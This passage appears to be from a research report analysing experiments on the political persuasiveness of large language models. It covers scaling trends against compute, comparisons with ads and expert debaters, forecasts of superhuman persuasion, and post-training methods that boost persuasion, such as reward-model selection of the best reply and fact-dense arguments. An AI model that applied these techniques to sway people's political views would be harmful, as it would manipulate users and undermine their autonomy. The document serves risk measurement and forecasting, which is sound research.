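Comparing these slopes with the one for single messages requires converting parameters to compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens. If developers train a model with ten times the parameters on the same amount of text, compute rises tenfold, and the single-message slope is 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. If they also use ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold, and the slope is about 1.5. The conversational slopes of 1.59 and 1.83 fall between these limits. There is no sign that persuasiveness rises faster with scale in conversations than in single messages, though no experiment has measured both slopes with the same models and participants.

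Models are clearly more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more, an increase of 48%, although the accepted paper reports 41%. The advantage of conversation was 0.7 points larger for GPT-4.5, a larger model, but two models tested in separate experiments are not enough to establish that this advantage grows with scale.

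### Why the trend looks flat for commercial models

The estimated gain for commercial models is close to zero, at +0.32 points, but its interval runs from −1.18 to 1.85. That range includes the slope for all models and, barely, the slope for open models, so commercial models could still be gaining from scale at either rate.

Some evidence still suggests that the commercial slope really is shallower. The estimated difference between the two groups is −1.39, with an interval from −2.72 to −0.11, which just excludes zero. But differences in the developers' post-training could also produce a shallower slope.

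An invented example shows how this can hide a real gain. Suppose that scale adds 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but the smaller models happen to have had post-training that made them more persuasive:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Effect of scale | Effect of post-training | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 6.0 | +3.0 | 9.0 |
| 10²⁵ | 7.8 | +1.5 | 9.3 |
| 10²⁶ | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 |

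Measured persuasiveness rises by only 0.3 points per tenfold increase. But if all three models had the same post-training, each would be 1.8 points more persuasive than the one before.

Other differences between models can outweigh the effect of compute. Grok 3, xAI's model from early 2025, used an estimated 2.2 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. If persuasiveness rose with compute at the rate seen in open models, Grok 3 would have been 0.6 points more persuasive, but it was 1.5 points less persuasive, at 9.05 against 10.51. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, about twice the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

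Errors in the compute estimates probably flatten the line further, since overestimating compute for some models and underestimating it for others tends to make a fitted slope shallower than the true one. A slope is also harder to detect among the commercial models because their compute spans only about 2.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the open models.

The open models are the better guide to how much persuasiveness a company would gain by scaling up pre-training alone. Results from the commercial models show that compute alone is a poor predictor of whether the next product will be more persuasive than the last, because companies also make other changes between releases.

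### Newer models against campaign advertisements

The newest models in the conversation experiments were from spring 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven later models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans and compared some of them with political ads. Each experiment covered two policies: raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college tuition charged to state residents.

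The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. Some talked to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. Others watched a 43-second video in which a person argued for lower college fees, and a control group watched a video unrelated to politics. Chen and colleagues mainly report the effect on the share of people who took the persuader's side, so an effect of one percentage point means one more person in a hundred took that side.

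On college fees, the four chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, ranging from 18.8 for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude. The advertisement raised it by 13.5 points.

The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault made the advertisement appear as a blank page. The researchers substituted the result of an earlier, similar experiment, in which an advertisement moved 9.7 people in a hundred. Reweighting that sample to resemble the new participants lowered the estimate to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots' effect was larger either way, by 7.7 people in a hundred with the adjustment and 3.9 without it.

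The college-fees advertisement moved the average rating by 10.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the chatbots moved it by 14.2. Professional video ads on policy issues typically move ratings by about 4.5 points, so the issue or the participants were probably easier to sway than usual. The chatbots' larger effect therefore does not show that they were more persuasive than the British chatbots, which averaged 9.4 points.

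Time also confounds the comparison. The advertisement lasted 43 seconds, while participants could talk to a chatbot for up to 500 seconds and typically read about 600 words from it. A conversation with these models moved more people than one viewing of this ad, but the experiment cannot separate the model's effect from the effect of the extra time.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless saw a change between generations, because their earlier study, which used Claude 3.5, had found no significant difference between chatbots and campaign ads. This is weak evidence that chatbots became more persuasive, since an experiment with more participants can detect a difference that a smaller one misses. A fair comparison would have tested the old and new chatbots in the same experiment.

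The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 with 6,157 participants. There was no advertisement, and each chatbot argued against whatever the participant already believed. Claude moved 18.7% of the people it argued with, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 14.7% and Grok 11.8%. The models did as the researchers asked except in one conversation, where Claude refused to argue its side.

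These averages combine very different results. When arguing for lower college fees, Claude moved 31.4% of the people who opposed them. When arguing against lower fees, it moved 7.1% of supporters, compared with 9.1% for GPT-5. The models were generally more effective when arguing for the liberal position, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to the models, the two issues or the kinds of people who held each view.

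### Does general ability drive persuasiveness?

Chen and colleagues attribute the newer models' greater political persuasiveness to their improved general abilities. If so, forecasters could use progress on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning to predict persuasiveness. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before.

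The conclusion implies that models with higher scores on the index should generally be more persuasive. The table gives both figures for each model.

| Model | Tested | Epoch AI's index | People moved per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August | 147.4 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 142.3 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 141.3 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 137.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 154.0 | 14.7 |
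| GPT-5 | November | 150.0 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | November | 147.4 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 146.4 | 18.7 |

The August figures are simple averages of the two issues, and the November figures are Chen and colleagues' own pooled estimates.

Neither experiment supports the idea that models with higher index scores are more persuasive. In August, Grok 4 had the highest score and was one of the two least persuasive models. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score and was the most persuasive. The correlation between score and persuasiveness was about 0.06 in August and −0.20 in November. With only four models in each experiment, these correlations could easily be wrong. Epoch AI also mostly scored models set to reason at length, and the chatbots in the experiments may have run with different settings.

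Comparing the August and November figures directly also can't show that the newer models were worse, because the chatbots talked to everyone in August but only to people who disagreed with them in November. Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so each company's older and newer models can be compared with it. Only two tests match closely enough for this: arguing for lower college fees and arguing against a higher minimum wage. The next table shows the average change in people's ratings across these two tests, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

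| Company | Older and newer model | Rise in index | Lead over Grok 4 in August (pp) | Lead over Grok 4 in November (pp) | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 | 12.7 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

(The gains come from unrounded figures.)

All three companies' newer models gained on Grok 4, which suggests that commercial models became more persuasive within a few months. The margin of error on each gain is about 3 points, so only Anthropic's is clearly above zero. All three gains also depend on Grok 4's November result, so they would be too high if it happened to do unusually badly then. The change of audience may have added a little to the gains, since people who disagree have more room to move. Grok 4's effect on ratings was about a sixth larger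 in November, so the change of audience probably accounts for only a small part of Anthropic's gain.

Gains in persuasiveness have not been proportional to gains in general ability. Anthropic's models rose least on the index but gained the most in persuasiveness. Google's and OpenAI's models rose three times as far on the index, but their gains in persuasiveness were less than half as large. Anthropic also leads on the share of people who changed sides, with a gain of 5.8 points, compared with 4.0 for OpenAI and 2.9 for Google.

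The data therefore support part of the claim, in that newer models probably persuade better than the ones they replaced. But something other than general ability seems to determine how much better. Differences in how companies post-train their models are a plausible explanation, as in the British conversation experiments. The researchers' instructions also mattered, since telling the models to rely on facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so.

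### Evidence on later releases

No published experiment has tracked persuasiveness by model release date using the same issues, participants and control group. The 2026 experiments on expert persuaders come closest in their range of models, which includes ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4. However, Hackenburg and colleagues pooled the models because they designed the experiments to compare AI with people.

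The AI in the 2026 experiments moved opinion by about 12.9 points. In the 2025 conversation studies, models given a similar instruction to supply information averaged 10.6. The 2.3-point rise is consistent with newer models being more persuasive, but the 2026 conversations were longer, with a median of 14 minutes compared with an average of nine. The debaters had also picked the policies they thought easiest to argue for. Either difference could explain the rise without any improvement in the models.

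*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between models from the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. But it included only five, four and three studies of them, respectively, so it could have missed a real improvement.

Some researchers avoid the cost of recruiting people by testing how well models persuade another AI. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved greater persuasion gains than smaller ones, both in a single message and over three rounds. The listener was always Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. A small model may yield to arguments that people would ignore, so these results cannot replace experiments on people.

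Researchers could track progress more reliably by including the same older model in every new experiment. Grok 4 made this kind of comparison possible for the two experiments in 2025. An openly available model would work better than a commercial one because researchers can keep an exact copy, whereas a company can change or withdraw its model at any time.

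## What extending the measured trends implies

Hackenburg and colleagues extended their trend line a short way beyond the models they had tested. They put the persuasive effect of the best commercial models of spring 2025 at 10.6 percentage points. The trend adds 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, so a model with ten times the compute would have an effect of about 12.2 points. One with a hundred times the compute would reach about 13.8 points, or about 30% more than the spring 2025 models.

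They stopped there, so anything below that goes further is arithmetic on their slope, not their forecast. It assumes that the line stays straight, which it may not, but it still shows how large a break in the trend each kind of superhuman persuasion would need.

### From compute to years

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, because log₁₀(5) ≈ 0.7. The yearly gain in persuasiveness is then

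1.59 × 0.7 ≈ 1.1 points.

Epoch AI puts the growth rate at four to six times a year. Combining the low ends of that range and the slope's interval gives 0.6 points a year, and combining the high ends gives 1.7. At the central rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months and a hundredfold increase nearly three years.

Compute may not keep growing this fast. Part of the growth came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI found had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends the largest models will reach that limit around 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing replaced it, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year and persuasiveness by 0.9 points a year, though companies could compensate by using more chips.

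Chip production could later limit growth to a slower rate. The leading companies have been increasing their compute faster than the world's total has grown, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on chip production once they hold a much larger share of that total. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, persuasiveness would rise by about 0.6 points a year.

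A hundredfold increase is about the most that existing equipment could deliver. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running flat out for a year, it would perform

1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 3.2 × 10⁷ ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs,

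or about a hundred times Grok 4's total. Real training runs fall well short of a chip's top speed, and few companies would give a whole data center to one model for a year.

### What each definition would need

AI has already met the weak sense of superhuman persuasion in text conversations. In the first two 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, its average effect was 13.9 points. Suppose that a clearly more dramatic ability would mean doubling this. The extra compute needed is

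13.9 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 8.7 orders of magnitude,

with a range from 6.5 to 13 across the slope's interval. (Starting from the AI's average of about 12.9 points over all three opinion experiments would make it 8.1.)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, an increase of 8.7 orders of magnitude would take about 12 years, but that is more a lower limit than a forecast. If the starting point is a model the size of Grok 4, Colossus 2 would need nearly six million years to complete the training run. The cost of the largest training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year, and 12 more years at that rate would multiply it by more than three million. Larger pre-training runs alone will almost certainly not double AI's persuasive effect.

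The strong sense requires a far larger effect. An AI with an effect of 13.9 points moves an average undecided person from 50 to about 64. Moving that person to 100 would take another 36.1 points, which corresponds to about 23 orders of magnitude (range 17 to 34). The next table repeats both calculations with the separate slopes that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for open models with identical post-training and for commercial models.

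| Slope | Gain per tenfold increase (pp) | Gain per year (pp) | To double 13.9 pp | From 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.1 | 8.7 orders of magnitude, 12 years | 23 orders of magnitude, 32 years |
| Open models | 1.83 | 1.3 | 7.6 orders of magnitude, 11 years | 20 orders of magnitude, 28 years |
| Commercial models | 0.32 | 0.2 | 43 orders of magnitude, 62 years | 113 orders of magnitude, 161 years |

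The year figures assume that compute keeps growing fivefold annually, so the longer ones only show how far away the threshold is. The last row is the least certain. The interval for the commercial slope includes zero and negative values, at which the effect would never double, but a slope at the top of the interval, 1.85, would double it in about 11 years.

Hackenburg and colleagues extrapolated further for single messages, from models with an assumed 300 billion parameters to models with 3 trillion and 30 trillion. On the best-fitting curve, which levels off, the 3-trillion-parameter models would be less than 1 point more persuasive and the 30-trillion-parameter models 1.25 points more persuasive. A straight line that adds 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters would give gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points. They also tried a power law, which gave gains of perhaps as much as 5 points.

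The levelling curve agrees fairly well with the flat slope for commercial models. Training a model with 100 times as many parameters takes 100 to 10,000 times as much compute, depending on how much more text the developer uses. A gain of 1.25 points over that range is 0.3 to 0.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 0.32 for commercial models in conversation. Both estimates are rough, but both suggest that more scale would add little at the top of the range.

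Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the curve levels off at about 12 points. An average undecided reader would therefore move from 50 to about 62, however large the model that wrote the message. They added that models trained specifically to persuade might have a higher ceiling.

Moving someone's rating from 50 to 100 is a severe test, because people can be convinced of a policy without rating it 100. Superhuman persuasion in the strong sense looks closer if we count converts instead. In the 2026 experiments, the AI already turned 48% of initial opponents into supporters, so a small improvement would let it convert most of them. But the trend is not evidence about whether AI could convince them of *almost anything*, because every point on it comes from issues on which many people were open to either side. With a steeper slope, AI would move people further on such issues, but it could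 still fail completely to change beliefs they hold dear.

A campaign's effect depends as much on how many people it reaches as on how persuasive it is. It can double its effect by reaching twice as many people, whereas doubling its persuasiveness by scaling up the model would take 8.7 orders of magnitude more compute. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the number of people who see a message in online media varies far more than its effect on each of them. An AI that becomes more effective than a campaign will therefore probably do so by talking to more people.

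### How a slow trend overtakes experts

A gain of 1.1 points a year sounds too small to matter, and over a scale of 100 points it is. Human persuaders, however, occupy a narrow part of that scale. In the 2026 experiments, ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points and coached elite debaters by 9.7. The distance between them is 5 points, which is

5 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 3.1 orders of magnitude,

or about four and a half years of growth in compute. On a line too shallow to double AI's persuasiveness in a decade, a model could go from the level of an average person to that of a coached champion within one.

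The shallow slope is therefore good evidence against superhuman persuasion in the strong sense, but almost no evidence against it in the weak sense. AI's win over the debaters shows that the trend has passed a nearby threshold, but gives no reason to think the trend is steep.

The same slope can help settle whether AI will keep pulling ahead. Mercier expects it to level off not far above the best human persuaders. The AI led the elite debaters by 4.6 points in experiments that finished by mid-2026. For a repeat of the contest in mid-2030 with equally skilled debaters, the slope for all models implies a lead of about 9 points, and the flat commercial slope implies 5.5. An experiment of the same size could easily distinguish between these.

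Extending the trend is less helpful for spoken debate. The AI lost 4.2 points when it had to write at a debater's length and speed, and regaining them through scale would take about 2.6 orders of magnitude, or almost four years. That assumes scale helps a restricted AI as much as an unrestricted one. It may help less, because a limit on words also limits how many claims the AI can make.

### Testing the line on 2026 results

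A forecast made with 2025 data should predict what researchers measured in 2026. The last 2025 conversation experiment finished on 12 May 2025 and the last expert experiment on 13 May 2026, so the line predicts a rise of about 1.1 points between those dates.

The comparison needs a correction for the instructions. The 10.6-point estimate for the best 2025 models averages over eight persuasion strategies that the researchers assigned at random, while in 2026 every AI used the strategy of supplying information. In 2025 that strategy beat the average condition by about 1.2 points and a plain instruction to be persuasive by 2.3. Adding both corrections gives a forecast of

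10.6 + 1.2 + 1.1 = 12.9 to 10.6 + 2.3 + 1.1 = 14.0 points.

The measured effect was 12.9 points across the three opinion experiments and 13.9 in the first two, so the forecast looks excellent.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same sum would give 11.8 to 12.9 even if scale had added nothing, and that just reaches the measured range. The uncertainty in the correction for strategy is as large as the gain from a year of scaling. The longer conversations, the debaters' choice of issues and the different control group in 2026 make the comparison even less certain.

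A shared reference model would remove most of these problems, and GPT-4o took part in both sets of experiments. The line gives a clear prediction for a comparison with it. A model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs has about 13 times GPT-4o's estimated compute, or 1.1 orders of magnitude more, and should beat it by

1.59 × 1.1 ≈ 1.8 points.

The reference must be exactly the same version of GPT-4o, however, and the 2026 article identifies it only as "ChatGPT-4o". The version can change the sign of the result. GPT-4.5 had an estimated 5.5 times the compute of either of the two GPT-4o versions tested in 2025, so the line predicts that it would lead both by 1.2 points. It led the August 2024 version by 1.9 points, which is reasonably close, but trailed the March 2025 version by 1.25.

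Another difficulty is that the developers of the newer models in the 2026 study have not published how much compute they used. Hackenburg and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 for the donation experiment because it had consistently performed best in the earlier experiments. Without knowing its compute, we can't tell whether it performed best because it was larger or because Anthropic trained it differently.

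A comparison of single messages is also inconclusive. In the 2025 conversation studies, GPT-4.5's message was 0.8 points more persuasive than GPT-4o's. For that difference in compute, the straight line from the earlier American experiment predicts a rise of 1.1 to 2.1 points, and the levelling curve predicts less than 1. The result is closer to the levelling curve, but the two messages came from separate experiments on different issues, which could easily change the gap by a point.

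### Where the straight line may mislead

Most of these calculations extrapolate far beyond the data. The 2025 models span 4.8 orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers' projection adds two more, less than half the measured range. Doubling the 2026 effect adds nearly twice the measured range, and going from 50 to 100 adds almost five times as much. The intervals around the slope reflect how precisely the researchers measured it, but they don't account for the risk that the trend isn't a straight line.

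To check whether the trend was straight, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a flexible curve alongside the straight line and compared how well each predicted language models left out of the fit. The curve did not do significantly better, so they kept the line. With only 17 models, though, a gentle bend would be hard to detect, and a bend too slight to notice over five orders of magnitude could make a large difference over 20.

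An S-shaped (logistic) curve is a simple alternative to a straight line that would run past 100. On this curve, gains become harder near the top of the scale. Suppose its slope around a rating of 60 matches the measured slope and the AI has already brought the average person to 63.9. Doubling the effect would then take about 10 orders of magnitude, only slightly more than the 8.7 on the straight line. Bringing the person to 99 would take about 61, far more than the 22 on the line.

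The 2026 data show a possible sign of such a limit. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with a starting rating at the 25th percentile (lower than three-quarters of participants) and only 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues think part of the difference may arise because people who already agreed had less room to change. They also cite communication theories that people have hard psychological limits on how far they can be persuaded. If such limits exist, the curve might flatten well before the end of the scale.

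Compute estimates can also be wrong. Epoch AI allows for a 31-fold error in its least precise estimates, which corresponds to 2.4 points on the trend line, or more than two years of projected progress. An error in one model's compute has a smaller effect on the slope, because the slope is fitted to many models, but it has its full effect on a prediction of how persuasive a particular product will be.

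The most serious problem is that the axis leaves out post-training compute, which developers are increasing. If post-training raises persuasiveness, models will become more persuasive than the line predicts without any increase in measured compute. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4 is only about 8% higher than the one Hackenburg and colleagues used for Grok 3. The line predicts a gain of 0.05 points from this increase, too small for any experiment to detect. Any detectable difference in persuasiveness between the two models would therefore come from changes the line doesn't account for.

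This also makes the conversion into years less certain. The 1.1-point annual gain combines a slope measured against pre-training compute with a growth rate for total training compute. If companies use a rising share of their compute for later training, pre-training compute will grow less than fivefold a year. The annual gain from scale would then be smaller than 1.1 points, though the gains from everything else could be larger.

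### Level shifts and slope changes

A trend line has a height and a steepness, and it can break in either one. In

effect = height + slope × orders of magnitude of compute,

a level shift raises the height once and leaves the slope alone. Every later model is more persuasive by the same amount, but each tenfold increase still adds 1.59 points. A slope change makes every further tenfold increase worth more, so the gap between the new trend and the old one keeps widening.

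The invented numbers below cover four releases, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The old slope is 1.6 points per release, the level shift is 3 points, and the steeper slope is 4.6 points per release.

| Release | Old trend (pp) | With a level shift (pp) | With a slope change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Second | 11.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Third | 13.2 | 16.2 | 19.2 |
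| Fourth | 14.8 | 17.8 | 23.8 |

Someone who measured only the first two models could not tell whether persuasiveness had jumped once or had begun to climb nearly three times as fast, because the second model would be equally persuasive in both cases. Telling the two apart requires measuring the third release, and by then the more persuasive models may already be in use.

Level shifts have already happened. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o equals the gain on the trend line from 2.2 orders of magnitude more compute, or about three years of growth. Combining the best available methods produces a larger shift. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, training and personal information in their 2025 experiments moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. That 6.5-point difference equals the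 gain from about four orders of magnitude more compute, or nearly six years of scaling.

Even shifts of this size would leave superhuman persuasion in the strong sense a long way off. Four level shifts as large as the GPT-4o gap would double the 13.9-point effect without any extra compute. Moving the average undecided person from 50 to 100 would take ten such shifts, and their effects would have to add up in full even as the room left on the scale shrank.

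The slope needed for a given date is easy to work out. Five years of fivefold growth add 3.5 orders of magnitude, so doubling the effect within five years would take

13.9 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 4 points per order of magnitude,

two and a half times the measured slope. Getting from 50 to 100 in the same time would take 10.3 points per order of magnitude, six and a half times the measured slope.

Progress in general ability recently sped up by about this smaller size of change. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. If persuasiveness sped up by the same ratio, it would gain about 2.6 points a year and double in a little over five years. On a straight line, it would take an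 undecided person to 100 in about 14 years. But so far the companies whose models gained most on the index have not gained most in persuasiveness, so the ratio shows only that a change of this size is possible in principle.

The index measures progress over time, while the persuasion trend measures it against compute. If a company found a new one-off improvement every year, its progress would appear as a series of level shifts when plotted against compute and as a steeper slope when plotted over time. The trend over time matters more for forecasting when an AI will reach a threshold, so repeated level shifts could make persuasive AI arrive sooner even if scaling never becomes more effective.

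Experiments could detect such a change fairly early. With one year of growth between a model and its successor, the effect would rise by 1.1 points at the measured slope and by 2.8 points at the slope that would double it in five years. If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 18 points, an experiment with about 1,800 people per model would detect the 1.7-point difference four times out of five.

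## Whether post-training and reasoning could break the trend

Companies can change a model's post-training, its instructions or how long it reasons before answering, and any of these could move its persuasiveness off the trend line. Hackenburg and colleagues tested post-training and instructions in their 2025 conversation studies. Researchers know much less about how reasoning affects persuasiveness.

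### Picking the most persuasive reply

The most effective training method in those studies left the persuading model unchanged and added a second model to choose its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained this reward model, another copy of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone. Given a conversation up to any point, the reward model predicts how far the person's opinion will move. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the last study), and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest.

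Post-training for persuasion added an average of 2.32 percentage points to two open models from Meta, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model with about 50 times its estimated compute. Commercial models gained much less, with an effect of −0.08 points in one study, +0.80 in the next, and +0.63 with the two combined.

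Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' own post-training makes a model's replies more alike, so the reward model has less to choose between. A simple model shows how this works. If the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve, then

gain per turn = accuracy × spread × m.

Accuracy is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the replies' true persuasiveness. Spread is the standard deviation of that persuasiveness. The multiplier m is how many standard deviations the best of several random replies typically lies above the average. For 12 replies, m is 1.63.

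If the accuracy is 0.5, the spread is 0.4 points and the gains add up over seven turns, the total gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.63 × 7 ≈ 2.3 points. These inputs are hypothetical and were chosen to give a total near the measured gain on the open models. With a spread of 0.1 points, the total is only 0.6 points, close to the result for commercial models.

| Candidate replies per turn | m | Gain with a spread of 0.4 (pp) | Gain with a spread of 0.1 (pp) |
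|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Doubling the gain from selection takes about a thousand candidate replies per turn. A perfect reward model would also only double it, by raising the accuracy from 0.5 to 1. Selection therefore produces a one-time increase in persuasiveness, which could be larger if the reward model had more varied replies to choose from. In the 2025 studies, the reward model chose only among replies written under the same persuasion strategy, so Hackenburg and colleagues think their result is probably a lower limit.

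If anything, selection makes the slope shallower, because it probably helped the large open model less than the small one. The small model gained about 3 points, and the average for both was 2.32. With selection, a model small enough to run on a laptop could be as persuasive as a commercial chatbot, so selection matters more for who can use persuasive AI than for how persuasive the best AI becomes.

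### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the two open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that training a model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive. Their 835 American participants read short texts on ten political issues. The texts came from versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had first trained on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. The imitation training then increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A last stage, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03.

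The comparison was with the conspiracy-trained model, so imitation may have partly repaired the damage from the first stage. GPT-4's texts also had no more effect than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the larger experiments. The null result from the 2025 conversation studies is a better guide to what imitation adds to a competent chatbot.

Reinforcement learning is more likely than selection to produce repeated gains. It adjusts a model's parameters so that it writes highly rated replies more often, and developers can repeat the process as the model improves, whereas selection can only pick from what the model already writes. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* reports that reinforcement learning made a 3-billion-parameter model more persuasive to the AI listener it trained against and to two others, though it remained behind the leading models. None of the 2025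 conversation studies used this method on the persuading models, so its effect on people could be larger than selection's.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

Ordinary product updates can change persuasiveness more than deliberate training for it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the 3.19 points the trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

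OpenAI keeps its methods secret, so the comparison cannot show which change in post-training mattered or whether anyone intended the effect. It does show that a level shift can happen in the less than eight months between the two versions, when scaling would have added about 0.7 points.

If companies could repeat this jump every eight months, persuasiveness would rise by about 5.5 points a year and double in two and a half years. The 2026 experiments on expert persuaders suggest that this has not happened. After correcting for strategy, a year of such jumps from the best models of spring 2025 would have put the AI's effect at 17 to 18 points, but the measured effect was 12.9 to 13.9. Other differences between the experiments are probably too small to explain the 4-point gap. The GPT-4o update therefore looks like a one-time increase.

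### Facts as a persuasion strategy

Of the eight persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, supplying facts and evidence worked best. It added 2.29 points to the 8.3-point effect of a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while the next-best strategy added 1.37. Two strategies from research on human persuasion, moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (first drawing out the listener's views), did worse than the plain instruction.

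To find out why facts worked, the study used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

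The researchers assigned strategies at random, but not numbers of claims, so an instruction to use facts may also have changed the tone or structure of the replies. Reward-model selection shows that claims cannot be the whole story. It added 1.15 claims per conversation on the open models, which at 0.30 points each is worth

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points,

or about 15% of the 2.32 points it gained.

Claims explain a larger share of the gain from combining the best methods. To estimate the combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which conversations would persuade best. The 500 it ranked highest had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. These conversations averaged 22.1 claims, compared with 5.6 across all conditions. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for 5.0 of the 6.5 points by which these conversations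 beat the average.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides a more direct test, in which chatbots argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. With an ordinary instruction, GPT-4 reduced belief by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when GPT-4 was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, and by 11.6 when it was told to inform people instead of persuading them. Chen and colleagues object that, in experiments of this kind, forbidding evidence might make a chatbot worse in other ways too.

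Whether the chatbot used facts mattered more than how many it used. When Costello and colleagues asked for the shortest replies that would still persuade, the chatbot wrote about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points, at least as much as with the longer replies. At 0.30 points per claim, making 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, but the upper end of the 95% credible interval for the reduction is 1.5. Costello and colleagues studied conspiracy theories, for which counterevidence is plentiful, so a few good facts may have been enough.

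### When asking for facts backfires

Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same fact-based instruction in their two American experiments, and on average it did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. The table shows how many people in a hundred each version moved to the chatbot's side.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
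| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

The loss for GPT is better established than the gains for Claude and Grok, which were small enough to be due to chance. The loss appeared in two models and two experiments, and for GPT-4.1 it was nearly three times its standard error. However, the experiments covered only two policies, while the British studies covered 707 issues.

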